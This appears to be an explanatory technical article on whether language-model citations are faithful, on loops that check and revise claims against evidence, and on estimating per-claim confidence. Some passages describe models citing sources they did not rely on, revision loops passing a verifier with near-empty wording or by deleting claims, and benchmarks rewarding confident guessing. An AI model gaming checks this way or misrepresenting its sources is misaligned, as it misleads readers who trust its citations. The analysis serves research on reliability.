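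Van Dort and Heuss expected the model's representation of the answer, here "Kampala", to be central to the decision. It was not among the strongest influences, and they suggest citing may run in parallel with answering. If so, a model could take its answer from memory and cite a document because the names match. Name matching would also help explain why planting "Emperor Penguin" in a passage leads the model to cite it.

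The study doesn't establish that citing and answering are separate, because van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one short document at a time. The irrelevant documents were similar sentences about other things, so the model could probably do the task reliably by matching names. A model might use other cues when several documents mention Uganda and only one names its capital.

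### Whether faithfulness matters to the reader

Someone who only needs a source for the release date of *Wonderwall Music* can find it in the encyclopedia passage, which supports the date however the model arrived at it. People, too, often remember a fact first and look up a reference afterwards. This reader needs only what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call "corroborative" attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, and not "contributive" attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it.

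A citation can be faithful even when the answer is false. After Abbas and colleagues altered the passages, one model wrote, with a faithful citation, that the first iPhone came out on 29 June 1967. Even when a model ignores a source that would have corrected its memory, a reader who checks the citation can catch the error, because the claim conflicts with the source.

These arguments assume that the reader checks the source and can judge what it says. Wallat and colleagues argue that this is hard in law and medicine, where documents are complex and misplaced trust can do serious damage. A reader who can't judge the document may take the citation as a sign that the model worked from it. A model that settles on an answer first may also ignore retrieved documents that contradict it. Checking its citations one by one wouldn't reveal the omission, because each could be correct.

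Faithfulness also affects how much weight a reader should give to agreement between an answer and its source. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model adds evidence if it would have given the same answer without the information it received, but not if it repeats that information. A correct but post-rationalized citation can therefore be stronger evidence than a faithful one, because the model's memory and the document agree, although both may go back to the same original text. The reader can't judge this without knowing what the model relied on.

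Faithfulness matters most when a citation is supposed to give the reason for a decision, as in law. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked models to choose the correct legal holding for an excerpt from a US court decision. When they replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice at most 21.7% of the time. The models may have ignored the precedent, or the rest of the excerpt may have contained enough to choose a holding without the name. A lawyer who only wants a relevant precedent could still use the citation, but one auditing the model's choice couldn't assume the precedent was the reason for it.

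## Revising an answer after its claims are checked

When claims fail a check, a system can give a model those claims and the evidence, have the model rewrite those parts of the answer, and check the new version. Published methods share this basic loop and differ mainly in when they stop and what they do with claims that never pass.

### The loop, step by step

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. The system splits the answer into claims.
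3. It looks for evidence for each claim, in the documents it has or through a new search.
4. A verifier labels each claim.
5. The system stops if every claim passes, if it has reached its limit on rounds, or if the last revision was no better than the version before it.
6. Otherwise, the model repairs the claims that failed by adding a citation, correcting a detail, narrowing the claim or deleting it. The system then returns to step 2 with the revised answer.
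7. After stopping, the system keeps the best version and deletes or flags any claim that still fails.

Suppose the George Harrison answer enters this loop with the encyclopedia passage as its only source. Three claims pass, and the verifier labels the claim about Bombay "not enough evidence". The system searches for where Harrison recorded *Wonderwall Music* and finds Hurwitz's article, which describes the sessions in Bombay. It adds a citation to the article and leaves the sentence unchanged.

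The article also gives a December release date for the United States, which conflicts with the claim about November 1968, so the model should narrow that claim to Britain. The system then has to recheck the claim about Harrison's age, because it depends on the release date (he was 25 on both dates). Step 6 therefore returns to the whole answer, not just the sentence that failed.

If the search had found nothing about Bombay, another round probably wouldn't have helped. Some claims have no source that a search can find, and a verifier may reject a sound claim every time, so the number of rounds needs a limit. *VERITYGATE* (2026) tests a system that describes structured data. Before any repair, the system cited the wrong type of evidence for a claim between 885 and 985 times in each set of 150 cases. One repair pass cut this to between 652 and 841, and a second pass with Claude Sonnet did not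 significantly improve the results. The system therefore makes one pass, keeps whichever version has fewer failing claims, and deletes the claims that still fail. This rule would delete the claim about Bombay if no source were found, even though the claim is true.

### RARR: search, compare and edit

RARR, which Gao and colleagues published in 2022, set the pattern for many later systems. It takes a finished passage from any model, looks for evidence and edits the passage to match. It goes through the evidence once, using Google's PaLM model with a few worked examples in each prompt. One example is a passage about the nasal cycle, according to which a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. RARR has five steps:

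1. **Questions.** PaLM writes questions covering everything in the passage that needs checking, such as how often the nostrils switch. RARR runs this step three times and pools the questions.
2. **Search.** For each question, RARR fetches five web pages, cuts them into overlapping extracts of four sentences, and keeps the extract that a relevance model ranks highest.
3. **Agreement test.** PaLM states the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the extract implies, then judges whether they match. Here the extract gives an average of about two hours, so they don't.
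4. **Edit.** If the answers disagree, PaLM identifies the wrong words and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible. It replaces "45 minutes" with "2 hours". RARR rejects very large edits.
5. **Evidence report.** RARR selects up to five extracts that together best cover the questions.

The third and fourth steps repeat for each question, using the passage as edited so far.

Searching with questions is safer than searching for the passage's own sentences. For example, a search for one passage's claim that California produces the most peaches found an article that supported it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

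The nasal cycle example also shows RARR's limits. The corrected sentence is still about sleep, but the extract gives an average and doesn't mention sleep. The passage also contains the claim that switching prevents a buildup of mucus. RARR would change this claim only if it found evidence against it. If it found nothing relevant, it would leave the claim in the text, unmarked. It would do the same with the Bombay claim if the search returned only the encyclopedia passage. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims it can't attribute, including some hallucinations, and recommend showing readers which parts lack support.

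An editor could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the passage with a copy of any retrieved document. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure preservation:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edits ÷ length, 0)

Here intent is 1 if annotators judge that the revision fully keeps the passage's original intent, and 0 if not. The number of edits is how many character insertions, deletions and replacements it takes to turn the old text into the new one. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" takes seven edits in a passage of about 170 characters, so preservation is 0.96.

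The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on single sentences from Wikipedia. Both used the same evidence. Attribution is the percentage of sentences that human annotators judged fully supported by the evidence, before and after editing. Preservation is also out of 100.

| Text to revise | RARR attribution | RARR preservation | EFEC attribution | EFEC preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
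| Answers to factual questions | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 | 35.4 → 48.3 | 10.4 |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 | 24.5 → 51.7 | 3.8 |
| Replies in conversation | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 | 13.2 → 48.7 | 23.7 |

Gao and colleagues describe RARR's gain as up to 13 percentage points, although it was 15 in their results for conversation. RARR changed only 10 to 20% of the text. More than half of the sentences still lacked full support afterwards, though the passages could have been repaired. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, preservation was still 88%.

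### Checking a draft from memory

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks a draft without searching. The model writes questions about the main claims in its draft, answers them separately from the draft, and revises the draft to fit the answers. Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) note in *Wyvern* that the answers come from the model's own parameters.

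The model answers each question without seeing its draft because it may otherwise repeat what the draft says. If asked only where Harrison recorded *Wonderwall Music*, a model might answer "London and Bombay", which would confirm the draft, or "London", which would lead it to delete a true claim. It has no source to cite in either case. The method can catch errors that the model makes inconsistently, but not those it repeats every time.

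Models also miss errors in their own writing that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests this by putting the same error either in the model's own output or in text from an outside source. The "blind spot" is the difference between how often models correct the error in each case. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind spot of 64.5% for 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often find the error but didn't check for it. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Developers can avoid part of the problem by having a separate model check the draft, or by presenting it to the same model as someone else's text.

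A separate verifier doesn't help much if the model revising the answer has no new information. In *Real-time Verification and Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) used a trained version of Mistral 7B to find false sentences and GPT-4o to rewrite them without additional evidence. Answers from three models had similar scores after revision, which meant a clear drop in factual accuracy for GPT-4o's own answers on one of the two datasets.

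### Newer loops

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) checks statements before the language model writes its final answer. The language model drafts an answer with citations from five passages, and an entailment model called TRUE discards every statement that its cited passages don't support. The language model then reads each passage separately and, if the passage seems useful, answers the question from that passage alone. TRUE checks these statements too. Finally, the language model combines the remaining statements into one answer and keeps their citations.

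VeriCite raised Llama3-8B's average citation F1 on four sets of questions from 44.4 with an ordinary prompt to 56.4. Average correctness fell slightly, from 26.2 to 25.6, mainly because of losses on open-ended and multi-step questions. The gain in F1 depended on the verifier. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, VeriCite raised F1 from 69.5 to 77.7, but without the checks it scored only 68.9. On 200 of these questions, F1 was 80.1 with TRUE as the verifier, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 73.0 when Llama3-8B checked its own statements.

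*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) repeats the whole cycle of checking an answer's claims and revising the answer. The system searches for passages about each claim and links claims and passages in a network. Each link records how likely a passage is to support or contradict a claim or another passage. Every claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, which the system updates using the links. It then labels the claim true if the probability is above 0.5 and false if it is below. A claim with no relevant evidence stays at 0.5 and is labeled "unverified".

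The system gives the model the false claims and the linked passages, and prompts it to correct those claims and remove the unverified ones. It would therefore delete the claim about Bombay if it had only the encyclopedia passage, whereas RARR would keep it. The loop stops when the share of supported claims reaches a chosen threshold or when a revision fails to increase that share.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this on 200 answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Half of the answers in the source collection were deliberately false ones written by a model. The share of supported claims rose by an average of 0.21 across four models, and from 0.78 to 0.97 for Llama-3.3-70B. But the average gain was still 0.17 when the same models corrected the answers from memory, without searching. The researchers suspect that the models had seen similar Reddit posts in training.

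Correcting answers from memory was much less reliable on history questions. About 89% of the claims in the original answers were already supported, and FactCorrector improved the score slightly or left it unchanged. When gpt-oss-120b corrected the answers from memory, the relative change in the score was −0.49, on a scale from −2 to 2.

*RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) describes a system for organizations that can't send confidential documents to an outside company. The system runs small models locally and writes long reports one section at a time. After each section, it extracts the claims, retrieves five passages for each and labels each claim supported, unsupported or contradicted. It accepts the section if at least 80% of its claims are supported. Otherwise, it turns the failed claims into search queries, finds more evidence and has a model revise the section, for up to three rounds. It prompts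 the model to remove or weaken any claim that the evidence still doesn't support.

Removing the checker from the version based on Mistral-7B lowered AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency with the source, in all three fields: from 76.7 to 73.3 for literature, from 78.5 to 74.2 for finance and from 78.3 to 73.7 for law. A stricter threshold of 0.9 brought little further gain and, in legal documents, caused unnecessary revisions because the checker rejected valid claims whose wording didn't appear in the retrieved passages.

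A threshold on the average lets some failed claims through. The Harrison answer has 75% coverage with the encyclopedia passage alone, so RH-RAG would search for evidence about Bombay. One more supported claim would raise coverage to 80%, and RH-RAG would accept the answer with the Bombay claim still unsupported. Contradicted claims also lower coverage no more than unsupported ones, so a section with 20 claims could pass even if the sources contradict four of them.

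A system could instead base its decision on the worst claim. The system in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) keeps revising a summary while any claim in it has a contradiction score above a threshold. For each such claim, a model notes the error and the correction from the evidence, then changes only the incorrect words. This rule wouldn't catch the Bombay claim because nothing contradicts it.

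| System | When it stops | What happens to claims that still fail |
|---|---|---|
| RARR | After going through the evidence once | They stay, unmarked |
| VeriCite | After combining the checked statements | It discards them before writing the final answer |
| FactCorrector | At a chosen share of supported claims, or when a revision doesn't help | They stay if the model hasn't removed them |
| RH-RAG | At 80% coverage, or after three rounds | They can stay in an accepted section |
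| VerityGate | After one repair pass | It deletes them |

### Higher scores without better answers

A loop keeps the wording that its verifier accepts, which isn't always the most useful wording for the reader. A model could get the Bombay sentence past a verifier by changing it to "Harrison worked on the album before its release", which the encyclopedia passage supports but which contains almost no information. The model doesn't need training to find such wording, because repeated revision and checking select for it.

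Several of these evaluations may also overrate the results because they use the same verifier during revision and for grading. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used the same model to correct answers and to grade them. VeriCite checks statements with TRUE, the verifier ALCE uses for grading. VeriCite's result was similar with DeepSeek-R1 as the verifier, which suggests that this overlap didn't account for much of its gain.

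*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) shows that citation scores can improve while another measure of quality gets worse. The system writes fact-checking articles, then adds missing citations and removes redundant ones. It scored higher than the baseline on citation precision (0.34 compared with 0.22) and recall (0.34 compared with 0.24), but lower on agreement with articles by professional fact-checkers (0.25 compared with 0.30). Hasan and colleagues conclude that their system supports individual sentences well but doesn't reproduce the argument that leads from the evidence to the verdict.

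Deleting text is an even easier way to raise a score. EFEC's high attribution in the table above comes partly from dropping sentences. Given a two-sentence passage about the head of an Indian pay commission and the dates of its creation and report, EFEC kept only the claim that the commission was created in 2014. The evidence supported that claim, so attribution was 100%, but annotators gave EFEC no credit for preservation. RARR kept both sentences and corrected only the error, changing the year of the report from 2016 to 2015.

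In Wyvern, the report-writing system of Motetti and colleagues, a model also deletes unsupported claims from the finished report and corrects imprecise ones. Citation recall rose from 60.9% to 73.8% and precision from 67.2% to 75.5%. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from correcting claims and how much from deleting them. A developer who reports such a gain should also report how many claims the system deleted and how many of those were true.

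### Edits that add errors

Evidence can mislead a model into changing a correct claim. In one of RARR's failures, a passage correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page about watching it on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and changed NBC to MeTV. The agreement test prevents some errors of this kind. Without the test, RARR used an article about invasive species in general to rewrite a claim that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, changing the cause to ships' ballast water.

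A correct edit can also make an answer inconsistent. In another passage, a model wrote that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion. On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, revision lowered the accuracy of the final answers by up to 2.6%.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured this kind of damage with 100 true claims, each paired with both supporting and conflicting evidence. An ideal corrector would have left every claim unchanged. A judge model rated FactCorrector's version as keeping the original meaning in 87% of cases with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. The test was deliberately hard, since few true claims come with so much conflicting evidence.

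FactCorrector also damaged ordinary answers. People reviewed 30 of its corrections, for answers that averaged 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims. It fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims, preserved 60.9% of the correct ones and lost 27.7% of the correct ones. On average, it fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims per answer. Some of the lost claims may only have been left out, which does less harm than making them false.

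Some of the damage done in revision comes from the verifier's mistakes. Luo and colleagues had people review 200 claims in investment memos that their system had labelled "refuted", and the reviewers agreed with the label for 188 of them. A loop that corrected all 200 would have changed the other 12 without good reason.

The final rewrite also needs to be checked. Every statement that reaches VeriCite's final stage has passed a check by TRUE, but with Llama3-8B on ASQA, the final answers had a citation recall of only 81%. Combining the statements seems to have changed their meaning or separated them from their citations. VeriCite does not check the answer again after this stage.

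### What revision costs

Each round repeats the claim extraction, searching and checking. FactCorrector compares every claim with every retrieved passage, so four claims and 20 passages would take 80 calls to a model, and another round would take about 80 more. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a small model to correct an answer in a single call. For all four models, it improved the Reddit answers less than the full system did, though the difference was small for Llama.

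Ko and colleagues reduce the amount of rewriting by checking each sentence as soon as the model writes it. This also stops an early error from leading to others, a problem they found in about 38% of answers. Compared with rewriting the whole answer at the end, their method reduced the amount of rewritten text by about 40% on one dataset and 32% on the other. It doesn't reduce the amount of text the verifier has to read.

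Revising only weak drafts also saves money, but it requires a good test for weakness. Hasan and colleagues revise a draft if it has fewer than three citations, uses fewer than two sources or contains a substantial factual sentence without a citation. Under this test, a draft with a wrong citation after every sentence would not be revised.

### Repair steps in a small research agent

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* compares the re-citing step described earlier with two other repairs, dropping unsupported claims and rewriting weak ones. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote short briefs, and a verifier that was not used in the repairs graded the results. In the table, support is the share of cited claims that their sources support, and recall is the share of relevant papers that the brief cites. The last column is the product of the two.

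| Version | Support | Recall | Support × recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.168 |
| Drop unsupported claims | 0.689 | 0.267 | 0.184 |
| Rewrite weak claims | 0.659 | 0.299 | 0.197 |
| Attach new citations | 0.672 | 0.275 | 0.185 |

All three repairs greatly increased support, by similar amounts, but they also removed citations to relevant papers. According to the paper's text, no repair beat the original draft on the combined measure, but the table shows small gains for all three, with the largest for rewriting. The paper reports no significance tests for these gains, so they may be due to chance.

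In a separate experiment with longer briefs, the model received a longer extract from each source before writing. Increasing the extract from 400 to 1,500 characters raised support from 0.446 to 0.581, while recall stayed at about 0.40, so the combined measure rose from 0.179 to 0.222. The two experiments aren't directly comparable because the briefs differed in length. Still, for a small model that has been given only the start of each paper, longer extracts are worth trying before a repair loop, since they added only about 235 tokens to each brief and left recall about the same.

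## Estimating how likely each claim is to be true

After searching and revising, a system may still have claims that its sources neither confirm nor refute. It can estimate how likely each one is to be true using signals from the model that wrote the answer. This estimate can't replace checking the citation or the source, because a model may be very confident in an error it copied from a source.

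### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

To measure calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, researchers sort a model's claims into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share true in bin − average confidence in bin|

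The Brier score needs no bins. If *p* is the confidence in a claim, and *z* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, then

Brier score = average of (*p* − *z*)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the measure that Ding and colleagues used for verifiers, tests only the order of the scores:

AUROC = P(true claim scores higher than false claim) + ½ × P(they score the same)

for a randomly chosen true claim and a randomly chosen false one.

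Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to ten claims and 0.6 to ten others, and six claims in each group are true. The assigned probability differs from the fraction of true claims by 0.3 in the first group and by 0 in the second. Each group holds half of the claims, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the claims at 0.9 contribute 6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9² = 3.30 and those at 0.6 contribute 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6² = 2.40. Dividing the total of 5.70 by 20 gives 0.285. The AUROC is 0.5 because a claim at 0.9 is no more likely to be true than a claim at 0.6.

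The table compares these scores with two other ways of scoring the same 20 claims.

| Confidence given to the 20 claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to ten and 0.6 to ten, as above | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to all of them | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to the 12 true ones, 0.3 to the 8 false ones | 0.36 | 0.132 | 1 |

The scores in the second row are perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help a reader who has time to check only five claims choose which ones. The scores in the third row are poorly calibrated, but any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 separates the true claims from the false ones. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives AUROC more weight than the other two measures because a model can get a good ECE just by giving every claim its average accuracy.

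Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. With some labelled claims, a developer can find that only 60% of claims scored 0.9 are true and replace that score with 0.6, which turns the first row into the second. Binned calibration does this by replacing each score with the share of true claims in its bin. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. With a constant of 2, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 becomes 0.55, so the order stays the same. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds. None of these methods adds information about a particular claim.

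### Token probabilities

The estimate that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. A system finds the tokens that express a claim and combines their probabilities. If the tokens "in", "November" and "1968" have probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, their product is 0.38. The product falls as a claim gets longer, so many systems use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.72 here.

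Using the probabilities the model assigned to its words takes almost no extra computation, but the developer needs access to them, which some commercial models don't provide. The system also has to match each claim to words in the answer. Decontextualization might turn "He was 25 years old" into "George Harrison was 25 when Wonderwall Music came out", which contains words the model never wrote, so the system has to trace the claim back to the original sentence.

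A token's probability reflects the choice of wording as well as the choice of fact. A model that gives one price nearly all the probability might split it between "10 cents" and "$0.10", making each look doubtful. Later training can also distort the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training but much less so after reinforcement learning.

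### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently the next time. A system can therefore ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and count how many of the answers contain each claim. If eight of ten answers mention Bombay, the claim about Bombay scores 0.8.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures the disagreement for a whole question. The system samples several answers and uses an entailment model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes

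semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of *q* × ln *q*)

where *q* is the share of the answers, or of their probability, in a group. Suppose ten answers about where Harrison recorded the album consist of six that read "London and Bombay", two "Bombay and London" and two "only London". Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 0.95. Grouping by meaning leaves shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.50. An entropy of 0 would mean that all the answers agree.

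Sampling works with any model that returns text, but it requires generating extra answers and checking whether they entail each other. Comparing ten answers in both directions takes up to 90 entailment checks. For a long answer, the system also has to match claims across samples that may cover different things, and a true but minor detail can score low because most samples left it out.

Samples can also agree on the same error. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a very small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, so the disagreement in meaning was low. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text could also repeat it in every sample.

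### Confidence the model states

A developer can simply ask. The prompt may request a number from 0 to 1 with each claim, or a phrase such as "fairly certain" that a program converts to a number. In a variant called P(True), the system shows the model a claim, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = probability of "True" ÷ (probability of "True" + probability of "False")

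A stated number requires access only to the model's text output. It takes a few extra tokens, or one extra call if the system asks for the number after the answer. P(True) also requires access to token probabilities.

The stated number is generated text, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compared both kinds of question with scores based on token probabilities and found the token-based scores significantly better at both calibration and ranking. Results also vary widely between models. On trivia questions, *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.310 for the confidence GPT-4o stated after reasoning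 step by step, and 0.047 for DeepSeek-R1.

### Classifiers that read internal activations

Before a model produces token probabilities, it holds a long list of numbers, its hidden state, from which it computes them. A classifier can read this state directly. The developer collects claims with known labels, runs them through the model, records the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer and word, and trains a small classifier, often

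confidence = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For a new claim, the system records the hidden state and applies the same formula.

Liang and colleagues explain why the hidden state might be a better signal of uncertainty than token probabilities or the meanings of sampled answers. The model computes token probabilities from the hidden state, then uses them to sample answers, and each step can lose information. In their mathematics example, the hidden state showed signs of uncertainty even though the samples agreed.

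The classifier takes little compute to run, but it needs labelled claims for training and access to the model's internal values, which companies rarely expose. Like a verifier, it may fail on text unlike its training examples. A related method, LitCab, trains a small layer on the final hidden states to adjust the token probabilities. In Liu and Wang's tests with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of requests called FactBench, LitCab raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.541 to 0.575, and made the ECE worse, from 0.162 to 0.212.

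| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token | Almost none | Many wordings fit one fact |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more answers and comparisons | The samples repeat the same error |
| Stated confidence | Text only, or token probabilities for P(True) | A few tokens or one call | The model states high confidence in everything |
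| Activation classifier | Internal values and labelled claims | Training, then almost none | The new text differs from the training examples |

### What happens over a long answer

Studies of long answers usually rely on verifiers to label claims, and wrong labels make good and bad confidence scores look more alike. Amit and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of true and false claims, a share *e* of random labelling errors moves AUROC towards 0.5 by about *e* × |2 × AUROC − 1|. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a score with a real AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.74.

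Their test, published in July 2026, avoids the problem by using tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a program or replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. A program generates the tasks and their correct answers, so the test doesn't need a verifier that could make mistakes. The six main tasks contain about 55,000 items, and the study covers more than 50 models.

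When Amit and colleagues used the average token probability as the confidence score, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. The models made more errors as they went on, and earlier errors led to later ones. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the next ones were right. In an experiment on the DNA task, replacing correct letters with wrong ones lowered the accuracy of later letters, and correcting wrong letters raised it by a smaller amount. Each token's probability depends on the text so far, so a model may be confident that a letter continues a sequence that already contains errors.

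The scoring rule probably exaggerates the rise. Amit and colleagues compare items by position, so a model that skips one letter gets most of the following letters marked wrong, even if it copies the rest perfectly. Accuracy was higher when they aligned the two sequences before comparing them, especially for logic problems. Facts in a biography have no fixed positions, so leaving one out doesn't make the next one false.

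With binned calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE) started high but dropped quickly and stayed much lower for most of the answer. The correction used labelled answers from the same model and task, which a developer may not have for open-ended questions.

Ranking within one answer was even weaker. A flag has to pick out the doubtful claims in the answer the reader sees, but researchers often calculate AUROC over the claims from all answers together. That figure can be high just because the model is less confident on harder questions. When Amit and colleagues compared only items from the same answer, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.70. Scores for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, worked better than scores for single items when pooled across answers. A system might therefore locate a doubtful sentence more reliably than the doubtful word in it.

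Models that reasoned at length before answering got more items right, but their confidence was worse at separating right items from wrong ones. The main text of the paper reports a 23.3% fall in AUROC, while an appendix gives a median fall of about 5% for reasoning models, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

### Training for claim-level confidence

In April 2026, Liu and Wang released a method that trains a model to list its claims, each with a confidence score, before it writes the final answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B write these lists, checked the claims with VeriScore, and had a larger model correct the scores. Supported claims got more than 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. Llama first learned to imitate the corrected lists. After a stage that kept its claims relevant and checkable, it learned to prefer a corrected list to its own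 original, which differed only in the confidence scores. A final stage rewarded true claims, but Liu and Wang applied that reward only to the words of the claims, to preserve what the model had already learned about confidence.

On FactBench, AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 and ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136. Even after this improvement, a randomly chosen false claim would score higher than a randomly chosen true one about a third of the time. The 16% gain in the paper's abstract matches a relative gain over LitCab. On LongFact, another set of questions that call for long answers, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 90.2% and AUROC from 0.591 to 0.669. VeriScore supplied the training labels and also graded the results, so the model may have learned some of VeriScore's quirks.

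Training worked less well on biographies. The share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration worsened, with ECE increasing from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better calibration to its uniformly low confidence, which happened to match its low accuracy. That doesn't explain why AUROC also fell, from 0.691 to 0.676, since uniform scores would have an AUROC of 0.5.

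They also tried rewarding truth and calibration together, with this reward for each claim:

*z* + (1 − (*z* − *p*)²) − ε

The first term rewards a true claim, the second rewards accurate confidence, and ε is a fixed penalty for each claim. About 95% of the model's confidence scores were above 0.9. Once most claims are true, distinguishing them from the false ones adds little reward. If 84% of claims are true, a model that assigns 0.84 to every claim loses only 0.13 per claim on the second term compared with perfect confidence, while replacing a false claim with a true one gains one point on the first.

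### A claim-level method against simpler ones

Abbasli and colleagues' method, from August 2026, needs no training of the model. It extracts claims from an answer and scores each with a weighted mix of two signals:

confidence = α × share of samples containing the claim + (1 − α) × verification score

For closed models, the verification score is the model's stated confidence; for open models, it is the geometric mean of the claim's token probabilities. The researchers chose α separately for each model where they had the data, then applied temperature or Platt scaling to the claims.

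The table shows the ECE on TriviaQA. The second column is the ECE of the answer's length-adjusted token probability without correction, and the third is the ECE after temperature or Platt scaling of that probability, whichever did better.

| Model | Claim-level method | Token probability | Token probability, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.200 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
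| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.126 | 0.310 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.096 |

Simple rescaling beat the claim-level method on all three open models, and even the uncorrected probability beat it on two of them. The claim-level method had an excellent result on GPT-4o, but its AUROC was 0.623, compared with 0.765 for the uncorrected probability, so the uncorrected probability would be the better guide to which answers to check. However, TriviaQA answers are short, and splitting an answer into claims should help most when the answer mixes true and false statements.

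On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions and false premises, the method's ECE for GPT-4o was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. The method's confidence must have been much too low. The average error rate as a system accepts more and more claims, starting with those given the highest confidence, was 0.002 for this method and model. The ranking was worse than chance, so the average could be that low only if almost no claims counted as wrong. Abbasli and colleagues conclude instead that the model confidently stated falsehoods and the method reproduced its confidence. Confident error remains a danger with such questions, but this result isn't evidence of it.

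### Why grading rewards guessing

Good confidence estimates are of little use if a model has learned to answer even when its confidence is low. Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that even under ideal conditions, a model that predicts text well should sometimes state false facts. For example, a calibrated model that doesn't know someone's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong, and the model could use these low probabilities to decide to write "I don't know" instead.

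Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage models from saying "I don't know" because only a guess could earn a point. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but judging by its scoring guide, "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

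They propose putting a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2 by mistake), so a guess with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a model that did well on a separate hallucination test could still lose on all the others.

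The argument shows that right-or-wrong grading favors guessing, but not how much of current models' guessing results from that grading. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about the paper. The best penalty for a wrong answer also depends on how much harm the error would do, which differs between a quiz and a prescription. Kalai and colleagues accept that any target is somewhat arbitrary, but respond that a model can adapt to the target if the instructions state it.

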